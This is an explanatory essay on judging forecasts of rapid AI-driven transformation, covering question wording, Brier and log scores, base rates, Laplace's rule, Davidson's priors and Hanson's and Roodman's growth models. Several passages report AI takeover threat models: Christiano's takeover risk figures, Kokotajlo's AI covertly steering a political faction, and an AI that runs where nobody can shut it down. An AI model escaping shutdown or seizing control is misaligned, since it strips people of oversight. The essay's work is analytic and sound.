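# How to evaluate predictions that the world will be transformed within a few years

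## What these predictions claim and why they are hard to judge

Predictions of rapid transformation are forecasts that a new technology will change the economy and society within a few years as much as earlier technologies did over many decades. A change of that speed and size is called a fast transition. In the 2020s most such forecasts concern artificial intelligence (AI), and they affect decisions people have to make now. A government that expects AI to do most office work by 2030 would have to revise its tax and pension plans immediately, while one that expects the same change by 2070 can leave most of the revision to later governments. Yet well-informed people who look at the same evidence disagree by decades about when the change will come.

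### The claim and its rival

*Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable*, by Steve Newman on the blog Second Thoughts, separates the question of how large the change will be from the question of how soon it will come. Newman regards predictions of massive change in the next few years as unrealistic, but he sees a strong case that within 50 years people will build AI whose effect would rival the rise of Homo sapiens. He calls the period that would follow the Unrecognizable Age. He argues that crossing a threshold can have large effects. For example, a virus whose carriers infect 0.9 other people on average dies out, while one whose carriers infect 1.1 can sweep through a population. AI may be nearing a threshold of adaptability. When earlier machines took over a job, workers moved to another job that no machine could yet do, but at some point AI systems could learn the new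 job faster than people can retrain for it. With robots of comparable skill and better manufacturing, an economy could then build more labour as it now builds more factories.

Newman accepts that regulation, fear for jobs and steps that nobody has automated will slow things down, but only "for a while". To show how such obstacles might stop mattering, he imagines a project on the asteroid Ceres, where there are no permits to obtain and no workers to displace. It begins in 2055 with ten thousand robots, which double their number every year and reach ten million by 2065. They then double every six months and reach ten trillion by 2075. The arithmetic is right, but the result depends on the assumed doubling times, and the scenario is not evidence about dates. His appeal to economic history is also weaker for the short run than for the long. Newman points out that the growth rate of world output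 has itself risen over two thousand years, but a reader replied below the essay that since 1950 the curve looks like a straight line on a logarithmic scale, which means roughly constant percentage growth.

Paul Christiano puts the danger much nearer. He helped invent a training technique behind modern chatbots, sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and heads the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to keep AI systems doing what people intend. In November 2026 he gave three public lectures in Toronto, speaking as a private citizen. In the first, he spoke of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years and some risk within six to 12 months (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). He means a takeover in which AI systems decide what happens on Earth, as people do now, and a person who tried to stop them would be as powerless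 as one individual against the US military. He would put the chance at roughly even if developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could.

A week later, on a podcast, he called the risk of an AI takeover in the next year "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He also gave "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence (AI far better than people at almost everything) within a year unless the industry slows. Mother Jones quotes him as saying there is a reasonable chance of a disaster within six months that kills very many people or overthrows the government, and calls that timing an outlier even among people who worry about such risks.

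In BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), Christiano asks what would happen if AI research saw a surge of new results like the one AI systems produced in mathematics in October 2026. AI research is messier than mathematics and depends more on scarce computing power, but the leading companies are trying hard to automate it. If AI sped up the research that leads to better AI, it would create a feedback loop. Christiano fears that such a loop would produce systems that nobody can control, and he doubts that the companies' methods for assessing risk are mature enough to catch the problem in time.

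On the opposing view, AI is a normal technology, and even a machine that works as promised changes ordinary life only as fast as firms, workers and public bodies can reorganise around it, which takes decades. Newman agrees with this view about the next few years and with Christiano about how large the change could be, so someone can accept a claim about scale without committing to a date.

### Why the claims are hard to judge

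Much of the difficulty in judging these predictions comes from their wording. Zvi Mowshowitz, on his blog thezvi, lists six different events that people may have in mind when they say how much time is left. They include the first AI system with a particular ability, the point after which human decisions no longer matter, and the death of everyone. When one forecaster wrote in November 2026 that humanity might soon no longer be in control, an OpenAI employee remarked that some people use such words for human extinction and others for a gradual loss of influence. Predictions with numbers can also be ambiguous. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, summed up an older interview as "40% by 2040, 15% by 2030" without naming the event. Constantin changed "more like 10% than 1%" to "about 10%" in a headline, although the original words would also fit 6% or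 7%.

Nobody can estimate the chance of an AI takeover the way an insurer prices a house against fire, by counting fires in thousands of similar houses. Christiano said in his first lecture that he knows of no quantitative model or comparable set of past events that would support a particular figure, and that any number, whether 10% or 90%, is therefore a subjective opinion. Economic transformation has slightly more precedent, but only in a few cases, such as the spread of farming and the Industrial Revolution, which happened under conditions very unlike today's.

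The absence of past cases is a reason to give a transformation a low probability, sometimes a very low one, but not zero. Sceptics often reply that nothing of the kind has ever happened, but that is true before every first event. Newman notes that for billions of years no species on Earth had built a technological civilisation, and then one did. His virus example shows how past cases can mislead. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 people carry a strain that each carrier passes to 0.9 others on average, and another 100 carry a strain that each passes to 1.1. By the 50th round of infection, the first strain causes less than one new case and the second nearly 12,000. A doctor who had met only strains of 0.9 and below would have seen every outbreak die out, but that record would be a poor guide to the next strain.

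Waiting would show whether a prediction was right, but too late for anyone who had to act on it. A worker who learns in 2031 that her occupation has vanished cannot use that knowledge to choose her training in 2027. The evidence available earlier is patchy. The November warnings drew heavily on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Four researchers from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, spent 11 weeks at the AI company Anthropic and concluded that AI progress there was running very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders cannot check the conclusion. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI's own data showed only a small speed-up on a similar measure.

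Low-probability forecasts are hard to judge because no single outcome can refute them. Suppose one forecaster gives a takeover within a year a 10% chance, another gives it 1%, and no takeover happens. The first gave that outcome a 90% chance and the second 99%, so someone who initially found them equally credible should now favour the second by only about 52 to 48. A takeover would count heavily against the 1% forecast but would not strictly refute it, since events with a 1% chance do sometimes happen.

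Forecasters also attach conditions. Christiano's one-in-three chance of superintelligence holds only if the industry does not slow down. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), by the forecasters behind the scenario *AI 2027*, likewise assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown". These are conditional forecasts, meaning that they apply only if a stated condition is met. Such conditions are legitimate, because the outcome does depend on what people decide, but they can be used to excuse a failed prediction. If one company pauses training for two weeks and no superintelligence appears, people can disagree about whether the forecast failed unless the forecaster said beforehand what counts as a slowdown. It also helps to give the condition a probability. For example, suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that nobody slows down, a one-in-three chance of superintelligence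 if nobody does, and a 5% chance if the industry does slow. The overall forecast is then 0.6 × 0.33 + 0.4 × 0.05, or about 22%.

Finally, a forecast can change the outcome it predicts. Christiano wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they have better security, which he thinks would take at least months. If they do and 2027 is uneventful, his warning may have been mistaken, or it may have been correct and useful, and the uneventful year alone would not be enough to determine which. Hopeful forecasts can instead help bring about what they predict. Newman describes a technology industry convinced that AI is worth trillions of dollars and unwilling to miss out. He estimates that annual spending is already about 15 times the peak of the Apollo programme. Spending on that scale makes rapid progress more likely.

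### Basic concepts of forecasting

A probability forecast assigns a number between 0 and 100% to a stated event with a stated deadline. A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply, so that about one in ten of the events given a 10% chance occurs. Measuring calibration takes many settled forecasts, because a single outcome reveals little about whether a probability was right. Rob Wiblin, who introduced the published lectures, calls Paul Christiano one of the most calibrated people he has met, but that is a personal impression rather than a count of forecasts. Christiano says that his most obvious past error was expecting slower progress than occurred, in a passage that thezvi (2026) quotes in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*.

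The base rate is how often a kind of event has happened in the past, and the reference class is the set of past cases used to calculate it. Suppose a builder adds up the stages of a kitchen renovation and promises to finish in six weeks, but 15 of the last 20 kitchens in the street took more than ten. Reasoning from those 20 kitchens is called the outside view, and it gives a 75% chance that this one will take more than ten weeks. Reasoning from the builder's list of stages is called the inside view. People who rely on the inside view tend to leave out problems they failed to imagine, such as a late delivery. The outside view depends on the choice of cases and can miss a real difference in the new one. Much of the dispute over fast transitions is about how much weight to give each view. Past growth rates make a fast transition look very unlikely, while the case for one rests on a mechanism,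 AI that does AI research, which has no close precedent.

A forecaster's median date is the date by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened. It can differ by years from the most likely date, which is the single year with the highest probability. In an invented forecast, the chances for the seven years from 2027 to 2033 are 6, 12, 10, 8, 6, 5 and 4%, and the remaining 49% covers all later years and "never". The most likely year is 2028, but the running total doesn't pass 50% until 2033. A late median also doesn't mean that the forecaster dismisses the chance of an early event. The researcher Ege Erdil has a median of 2040 for full automation, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Yet he gives about a 20% chance to a closely related event, the arrival before 2029 of AI systems more competent than any human expert. Daniel Kokotajlo,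 who co-wrote *AI 2027*, gives that event more than 50%.

### Scoring a forecast

A scoring rule is a formula that grades a probability forecast once the outcome is known. The Brier score, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, is

(p − outcome)²

where p is the stated probability and the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The logarithmic score is

−ln(probability given to what actually happened)

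where ln is the natural logarithm. For both, lower is better. Applied to the two forecasters above, they give:

| Stated probability | Brier, event happens | Brier, no event | Logarithmic, event happens | Logarithmic, no event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 2.30 | 0.11 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.0001 | 4.61 | 0.01 |

Under both formulas, forecasters can expect their best score when they state the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the chance is q but states p, the expected Brier score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest when p equals q. The same holds for the logarithmic score. The formulas differ in how they treat rare events. If the two forecasters give their 10% and 1% to 100 separate events and five happen, the 1% forecaster has a slightly better Brier total, 4.91 against 5.00, but the 10% forecaster has the better logarithmic total, 21.5 against 24.0. The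 Brier score for a single forecast never exceeds 1, whereas the logarithmic penalty grows without limit as the probability given to the actual outcome approaches zero. This matters for a tail scenario, an outcome with a low probability and very large consequences, because the difference between one chance in a hundred and one in a thousand may decide which precautions are worth taking.

### A running example

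We can illustrate the method with the forecast that world output, adjusted for inflation, will grow by at least 30% in some calendar year from 2027 to 2031. Growth of 30% a year or more, about ten times the recent rate, is called explosive growth. The forecast has a number and a deadline, but it does not cover everything that Newman and Christiano describe. Newman's robots of 2055 would come too late to count, and a takeover that wrecked the economy would not make the forecast true either.

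Judging such a prediction starts with its exact wording, including whose figures count. The next step is to use history to set a starting probability. Evidence for the research feedback loop can raise that probability, while laws, permits, deliberate pauses and the time a technology needs to spread through an economy can lower it. Earlier forecasts of rapid change give some idea of how far to trust the reasoning. After these steps, an evaluator can settle on a probability, compare it with expert panels, bets and market prices, and decide which new observations should change it.

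## Restating the prediction so that it can be checked

Nobody can grade the prediction "the world will be unrecognisable by 2031", because two people could live through 2031 and disagree about whether it had come true. A checkable version names something to measure, a threshold, a deadline and the source that will be used to judge the result. Writing one also forces the forecaster to choose among several different claims, because a new technology goes through several steps before it changes daily life. The table gives one possible question for each step, with thresholds invented for illustration.

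| Step | A question that someone could settle |
|---|---|
| A capability exists | By the end of 2028, does an AI system complete at least 80% of a fixed set of software jobs that each take a skilled person a month? |
| A product works | By the end of 2029, does a company sell that service for less than a person charges, and refund customers when it fails? |
| Many people use it | By the end of 2030, do at least half of US firms tell the Census Bureau that they use it every week? |
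| Output or employment changes | Does world output grow by at least 30% in some calendar year from 2027 to 2031? |
| Daily life changes | In 2031, do US adults spend a quarter less time at paid work than in 2026, according to the official time-use survey? |

### From capability to daily life

A forecaster can be right about AI's capabilities, at the top of this table, and wrong about its economic effects, at the bottom. Todd (2026) checked his own forecasts and other people's in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. In August 2025 he had expected AI systems to solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. They reached 94% by September 2026. AI use also slightly exceeded expectations. AI assisted 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, when most forecasters had predicted 4%. Yet there was no large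 effect on employment or on gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces in a year.

Many economists expect a gap of this kind to last. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) gave respondents three scenarios for AI progress by 2030, and told them that these described capabilities, not adoption. In the rapid scenario, AI systems outdo people at most mental and physical tasks and surpass all freelance software engineers, paralegals and clerical workers. Economists gave this scenario a 14% chance on average. Even when they assumed it would happen, their median forecast for US growth in the late 2040s was only 3.5% a year, compared with 5.3% among AI specialists. Nobody has observed such a situation, so these forecasts may be badly wrong. But unfinished technology can't explain them, because the paper counted a capability as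 achieved only if AI could do the work as cheaply and reliably as a person.

Separating the steps also helps people find out where they disagree. Two people arguing about 2031, for example, might debate test scores when they actually disagree about how fast hospitals will change their procedures. Karger and colleagues found that experts' long-run economic forecasts differ mainly because the experts disagree about what very capable AI would do to an economy, and less because they disagree about when it will arrive. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a survey published by Anthropic, found a wide gap over capability instead. In that survey, 91% of Anthropic staff but only 39% of US adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the connection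 was about equally strong. The two results are compatible, since Karger and colleagues looked mostly at differences among experts, while Sacher and colleagues compared one company's staff with the public.

### What each measure leaves out

An economy that grows by 30% a year doubles in about 2.6 years. A threshold of 30% is so far above the usual growth rate of roughly 3% that ordinary measurement errors would be unlikely to decide the result. But it excludes some very large changes. Growth of 15% a year would fall short of the threshold, even though it would double world output in five years, faster than anything on record.

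*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) proposed a test for how abruptly AI will go from having a small influence on the world to having an overwhelming one. As quoted by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, the test classes the change as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year and a one-year doubling means 100%, so under a slow takeoff people would see a few years of extraordinary growth in output before the year in which it doubles. The test has no deadline, so it can show whether a transformation came with economic warning signs but not whether it came by 2031. It also doesn't apply if output never doubles within a year.

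The test can also classify a takeoff as fast when AI has improved gradually for years. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* raises this objection, on the grounds that AI would produce only a small share of output until near the end. A reader's reply works through a case in which AI can replace human workers perfectly and its output triples every year. The first one-year doubling of world output then starts when AI produces as much as people do. If human output grows by 3% a year, total output will have risen about 2.2-fold over the previous four years, so the takeoff counts as slow. If AI output instead grows tenfold a year, the first one-year doubling starts when AI produces only an eighth as much as people, and total output has risen by just a quarter over the previous four years. The takeoff then counts as fast, even if AI had been improving at that steady rate for a decade.

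Labour-force participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. In the rapid scenario, the experts whom Karger and colleagues surveyed expected the US rate to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, but they attributed only about half of the fall, or around 10 million jobs, to AI. A drop in the rate therefore wouldn't be enough to show that AI had caused it. People who lose their jobs and keep looking for new ones still count as participants, so the rate could hold steady through mass unemployment. It could also hold steady while everyone's work changed completely.

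Energy use would rise in a physical expansion such as Newman's multiplying robots, and measuring it does not require adjusting for prices. But more efficient machines can do more with the same energy, and an AI system that transformed medicine or warfare might need little energy. Data centres can also push up electricity use before anyone outside the industry notices a benefit.

A judge can rule on matters that no statistical office covers, such as whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of mental work, exists yet, but the verdict depends heavily on who the judge is. In October 2026 the publication Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers and gave them all the same definition. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3% said AGI already existed, and 3.9% said nobody could ever build it. The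 poll is small, but it shows why anyone writing a question about AGI has to name the judge in advance.

Forecasts of a judge's verdict are easy to misread, too. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a standing panel of AI experts called LEAP, asked panellists how the panel would describe AI in 2030. The average expert thought that 23% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's report first presented this as a 23% probability of the rapid scenario, then corrected the wording after criticism. The two claims are different, because someone who is certain that exactly 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario gives a majority for it no chance.

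### Why GDP can miss a transformation

Real GDP is spending corrected for changes in prices, and this correction can hide a huge technical advance. Suppose a household spends $100 on a fixed basket, half of it on things AI can make cheaper and half on things it can't, such as land. If the first half becomes ten times cheaper, the basket costs $55, and the same income buys 1.8 times as much. If it becomes 10,000 times cheaper, the basket costs just over $50, and the same income buys twice as much. The cost reduction is 1,000 times larger in the second case, but measured output is only 10% higher. Wholly new goods are even harder to account for, because they had no price the year before. *The Ambiguous Economics of Full Automation* points out that full automation speeds up GDP growth in standard models, but that even this result can fail once economists allow for new goods. *GDP and prosperity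 across technology paths* (Trammell, 2026) argues that technology could in principle develop many times faster with little change in real GDP growth. These arguments give no probability for that outcome, but because it is possible, a year of 5% growth wouldn't rule out a transformation.

GDP can also rise while people become less safe, since it includes spending on weapons and on repairing damage. And it may rise too late to warn of a shift in power. In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo argues that the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the danger from AI, could come years before growth picks up. To speed up the whole economy, AI has to be cheaper than the workers it replaces, and companies have to design products and build factories. A single system that cost a million dollars a day to run could be too expensive for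 that and still direct a political faction from behind the scenes. He gives the example of European conquest. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world economic growth did not really pick up until around 1850.

Kokotajlo warns against relying heavily on this analogy, and he accepts that the point of no return could come after growth accelerates. Christiano's argument for a slow takeoff suggests that growth would accelerate first, because someone will probably build a slightly worse version of very powerful AI earlier, and that version would raise growth almost as much. The dispute is about whether the skills needed to gain power will arrive before the skills, prices and factories needed to enlarge an economy. Nobody knows, so a low probability of 30% growth does not imply an equally low probability of a takeover.

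### How wording moves the answer

A small change in the description of an event can move the forecast by decades. In October 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the answers to two similar questions. One was when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The other was when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. For both, the researchers told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption. The combined forecast reached a 50% probability in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations. The researchers calculated these dates by fitting a probability curve to each person's answers, averaging the curves and finding the year in which the average reached 50%. Neither date is therefore the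 middle respondent's answer, although people often call them medians.

Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates ought to be close together. Grace and colleagues do not know why the dates are 69 years apart. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about occupations, respondents had to estimate dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about such a job may have led them to give later dates.

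The form of the answer also affected the forecasts. Half the respondents gave a probability for each of several years, and the other half gave a year for each of several probabilities. On the question about tasks, the first group's forecast reached 50% after 34 years, and the second group's after 17.

AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the date for tasks had moved to 2042 and the date for occupations to 2098, which still left a gap of 56 years. The analysis covered 1,580 respondents, and only about 10% of those invited replied. Researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts found people to invite.

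One way to handle the gap is to pool the answers to the two questions. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* does this for the 2023 survey and gets a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This range reflects the uncertainty better than either date alone, but it may blend forecasts of two different events. Definitions also change as people repeat them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes the earlier date as the one for machines that can do most professions as well as a typical person. That is a much easier standard to meet than doing every task better and more cheaply.

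### Forecasts with conditions

A condition, like an outcome, needs a threshold and a deadline. To make "no substantial deliberate slowdown" checkable, a forecaster could say that a slowdown has happened if, before the end of 2030, a law, treaty or public agreement stops at least two of the three developers with the most computing power from training more capable models for six months in a row. The overall forecast is the average of the two conditional probabilities, weighted by the chance of each case, as in the earlier example that came to 22%, so it must lie between them. Someone who puts explosive growth at 2% without a slowdown and 1% with one cannot consistently give it 5% overall. Karger and colleagues checked their respondents' forecasts for this kind of error and invited people with inconsistent answers to revise them.

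A prediction with an "if" in it can mislead when the condition depends on the same things as the outcome. Suppose AI progress has a 30% chance of being fast, and governments or companies would slow it down with a probability of 60% if it is fast and 10% if it isn't. The chance of no slowdown is then 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.9, or 75%. But progress is fast in only 0.12 / 0.75, or 16%, of the futures without a slowdown, because fast progress makes a slowdown more likely. A forecaster who says "30% if nobody slows down" may mean "30% if slowing down were impossible". Multiplying that 30% by 75% gives a 22.5% chance of fast progress without a slowdown, but the correct figure is 12%.

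The same multiplication applies to the steps from capability to daily life. If someone gives a capability a 60% chance, wide use a 50% chance once the capability exists, and explosive growth a 10% chance once use is wide, this route to explosive growth has a probability of 3%. Each probability has to be conditional on all the earlier steps having happened.

### A rule for the running example

The forecast about explosive growth needs a rule that a stranger could apply in 2032:

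> The forecast comes true if, in at least one calendar year from 2027 to 2031, world GDP at constant prices is at least 1.30 times its highest level in any earlier year. Each year is judged by the World Bank's world total as it stands on 31 December of the following year. If the World Bank has published no figure by then, the International Monetary Fund's growth rates are used instead. If neither has published a figure, that year counts as a no. The cause of the growth does not matter, and no slowdown, war or other event cancels the question.

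Comparing output with its highest earlier level excludes growth that is only a recovery. If a war cut output by 30%, returning to the old level would be growth of 43%. Because the figures are read on a fixed date, later revisions can't change the result.

Comparing calendar-year totals makes the forecast harder to fulfil than it looks. If output is flat until July 2031 and then starts growing at 30% a year, the total for 2031 is only about 3% above the total for 2030. Steady 30% growth would have to begin by January 2030 to fulfil the forecast, although faster growth could begin later.

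Four additional questions cover changes in work, health, control and safety that might not show up in world output. Another evaluator could reasonably choose different thresholds.

- In any year up to 2031, does labour-force participation among Americans aged 25 to 54 average at least five percentage points less than in 2026? The Bureau of Labor Statistics decides. The age limits remove most of the effect of an ageing population.
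- Is the US death rate from cancer in 2031, adjusted for age, at least 25% lower than in 2026? The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention decides. A cheap cure could save many lives and add little to GDP.
- Before 2032, does the government of a G20 country state publicly that an AI system ran for at least 30 days on computers that neither its developer nor any public authority could shut down? A completed takeover might leave nobody free to settle a question about it, so this one concerns an earlier stage.
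- Before 2032, does an official inquiry in a G20 country find that an AI system, or people using one, caused an event that killed at least 10,000 people within a year?

More than one of these answers could be yes, so an evaluator should not simply add their probabilities. If each of the four had a 5% chance of being yes, the chance of at least one yes could be anywhere from 5% to 20%.

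## Finding a starting probability in history

An evaluator needs a starting probability before considering arguments about how AI might speed up growth. World output has never grown by 30% in any year on record, so a simple count of past cases gives a probability of zero, which is too low for something that merely hasn't happened yet. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace found a better method while working on the similar problem of how sure someone can be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen every day so far.

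### Laplace's rule

Assume that the event has the same chance p of happening in every year, and that p could be anything from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely. For a given p, the chance of n years without the event is (1 − p)ⁿ. The average of this over all values of p is 1/(n + 1). In the same way, the chance of n + k years without the event is 1/(n + k + 1). Dividing the second result by the first gives the chance that the next k years will also pass without the event, now that n years have done so. That chance is (n + 1)/(n + k + 1), so the chance of at least one event in the next k years is

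k / (n + k + 1)

In the running example k is 5, for the years 2027 to 2031. The result depends on where the count of past years begins.

| Start of the count | Years without the event (n) | Chance of 30% growth in 2027–2031 |
|---|---|---|
| Farming | 10,000 | 0.05% |
| Industrial growth | 200 | 2.4% |
| AI research | 70 | 6.6% |

Starting with farming assumes that a year when nearly everyone farmed by hand is as good a guide to 2030 as last year is. Starting 200 years ago assumes that only industrial economies are relevant, and that 30% growth was about as likely then as it is now. Starting with AI research assumes that AI is the only likely cause and that its chance of success has been constant since the field began. Most historians of the field date its start to a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College.

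Laplace's rule doesn't help in choosing among these counts, because it requires every year counted to have had the same chance but provides no way to identify those years. Someone who counted only the four years since ChatGPT appeared would get 5/10, or 50%. The same event belongs to many sets of cases with different base rates, which is known as the reference class problem.

Another fault of the rule is that it gives an event a 50% chance of happening in the first year (when n is 0 and k is 1). Tom Davidson worked out what the rule implies for AGI in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving. Davidson defines AGI as programs that can do virtually any mental task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Counting from 1956, Laplace's rule gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving between 2021 and 2036. But it would also have given researchers a 91% chance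 of building it in their first ten years. For the same research, that figure becomes 83% if each trial lasts two years and 99% if each lasts a month.

### A lower chance for the first year

Laplace's rule works as if someone had already watched two imaginary years, one with the event and one without. Davidson keeps the imaginary success but adds more imaginary failures. If the chance in the first year is 1 in N, the chance of at least one event in the next k years, after n years without any, becomes

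k / (N + n + k − 1)

Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2. To find a more realistic N, Davidson looked at several reference classes, including ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build and technologies that transformed work and society. He listed 11 examples of the first kind, with a median completion time of 75 years. He considers all of these comparisons weak. In an online discussion of *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, he notes that his list of fast technical advances leaves out the many projects that failed. He settled on a first-year chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, with a central value of 1 in 300.

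With that value, 64 years of failure lower the yearly chance only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364, which gives AGI a 4% chance of arriving by 2036. Davidson also counted trials by the amount of research done or computing power used instead of by years. Both were growing quickly, so the coming years contained more trials, and the chance by 2036 rose to 8% when counting research and 15% when counting computing power. He gave each of the three counts an initial weight of 30% and kept 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible. After adjusting the weights for the failure to build AGI so far, he arrived at 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other inputs he found plausible gave between 1% and 18% by 2036.

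These figures deliberately exclude evidence about how capable AI systems have become. In 2021 Davidson thought this made his near-term numbers too high, because the best systems were nowhere near AGI. Five years of rapid progress have weakened that reason. A reader quoted in *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* makes the more basic objection that research has no clear "first trial" to assign a probability to. Davidson's defence is that the results depend much more on the inputs than on treating research as a series of trials. When he instead modelled AGI as a sequence of steps, the chance of success was much lower in the early years, but after a few decades it was within a factor of two of the original model's.

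The same correction changes the running example. If 30% growth had a 1 in 300 chance in the first year, counting from the start of AI research gives 5/374, or 1.3%, and counting from the start of industrial growth gives 5/504, or 1.0%, so the starting date now matters much less. Davidson chose the 1 in 300 figure for AGI, which could arrive without causing 30% growth within five years, so 1.3% may be too high for growth through AGI.

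### Models of accelerating growth

Both formulas treat the past as a series of identical failures. They leave out the fact that growth in world output has become much faster over the long run.

Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000) describes the past two million years as three eras of steady growth. In his preferred model, output doubled every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming, and will double every 6.3 years under industry once the change from farming is complete. That change shortens the doubling time by a factor of about 144. If the next change is equally large, output will double every 2.3 weeks. A simpler version of the model gives doubling times for the next era from about two and a half weeks to four years. Growth at the slow end of that range would be too slow to fulfil the running example.

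To estimate when the next era might begin, Hanson assumed that the industrial era would multiply output by as much as earlier eras had. Different versions of this calculation gave ten dates between 1963 and 2162. Three have passed, and one is 2032, but none falls between 2027 and 2031. He also tested the method by refitting his preferred model to data that ended in 1900. The refitted model predicted a 22-fold rise in output during the 20th century, but the actual rise was 37-fold. It also put the midpoint of the industrial transition at 2060 instead of 2020. Hanson concluded that the method is worse at predicting timing than growth rates. In the final version of the paper, he claims only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new era within a century.

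His model has also overestimated growth since he published it. It implies that growth in 2020, the midpoint of the transition, would be halfway between the farming and industrial rates, or about 5.5% a year. The actual rate has been closer to 3%.

David Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, replaces the separate eras with one equation. In simplified form it is

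growth rate = s × (world output)ᴮ

where s and B are constants. If B is 0, growth stays constant. If B is above 0, a larger economy grows faster, because it produces more ideas and everyone can reuse them. Output then goes to infinity at a definite date. Roodman added random shocks and fitted the equation to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC. He found a B of 0.55, which means that growth speeds up by nearly half each time output doubles. The median date for infinite output is 2047, and other selections of the data move it to between 2041 and 2060. With an alternative set of historical estimates that ends in 2000, the date is 2022.

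Roodman does not expect infinite output, which would break the laws of physics. He takes the result as a sign that the economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest and could collapse as well as take off. When he let growth use up natural resources in a simulation, output soared and then fell to zero. He also recalls that in 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar equation to world population, and it projected an infinite population on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth has instead slowed to about 1% a year.

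World output, too, has fallen behind the equation since 1960, and this pushes the date much later. Without the random shocks, output would reach infinity in 2047 only if growth in 2019 had been 1/(0.55 × 28), or about 6.5%. The real economy was growing about half that fast. If the equation starts from 3% instead, growth takes (1/0.03 − 1/0.30)/0.55, or about 55 years, to reach 30%.

### Steady growth and doubtful data

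According to Roodman, output per person in the United States has grown remarkably steadily since 1820, by an average of 1.7% a year. Growth in the world as a whole kept accelerating for longer, then stopped accelerating. *Hyperbolic growth*, a blog post by Paul Christiano, lists how long each doubling of world output has taken since the year 0. The first took 1,000 years, and the next seven took 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15. The 15-year doubling ended in 1975 and corresponds to growth of 4.7% a year. The next took 20 years, and the one after that took even longer.

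This is the best evidence against explosive growth, since the data are good and come from economies like today's, but it is easy to read too much certainty into it. Suppose, for illustration, that growth averages 3%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. A bell curve then gives growth of at least 30% a chance of about one in 10⁷² in any year. Roodman's equation gives about one chance in 10⁶⁹ that the explosion never comes. The two models make opposite outcomes almost certain because each calculation assumes that its own model is right. The chance that the model is wrong is far larger than either number. In a second report for Open Philanthropy, on explosive growth, Davidson similarly concludes that 120 years of steady growth are too few to rule out another acceleration.

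The ancient data are much worse. Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) found very little support for the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 claim that the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the economy from the beginning of farming until the 20th century. As far as Garfinkel could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BC come from a single speculative paragraph in an older book. Growth certainly sped up around the Industrial Revolution, but a one-time increase in the growth rate fits the evidence at least as well as a trend of rising growth over millennia.

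Roodman's series has the same weakness. He assumed an income of $400 per person in 10,000 BC and filled gaps before 1500 by assuming that income rose with population, so part of the smooth acceleration comes from his own assumptions. He checked what happens if the old figures are all too high or all too low, and the median date moved only to 2050 or 2043. But that check covers only errors that all run in the same direction, and it would not show whether growth came in steps.

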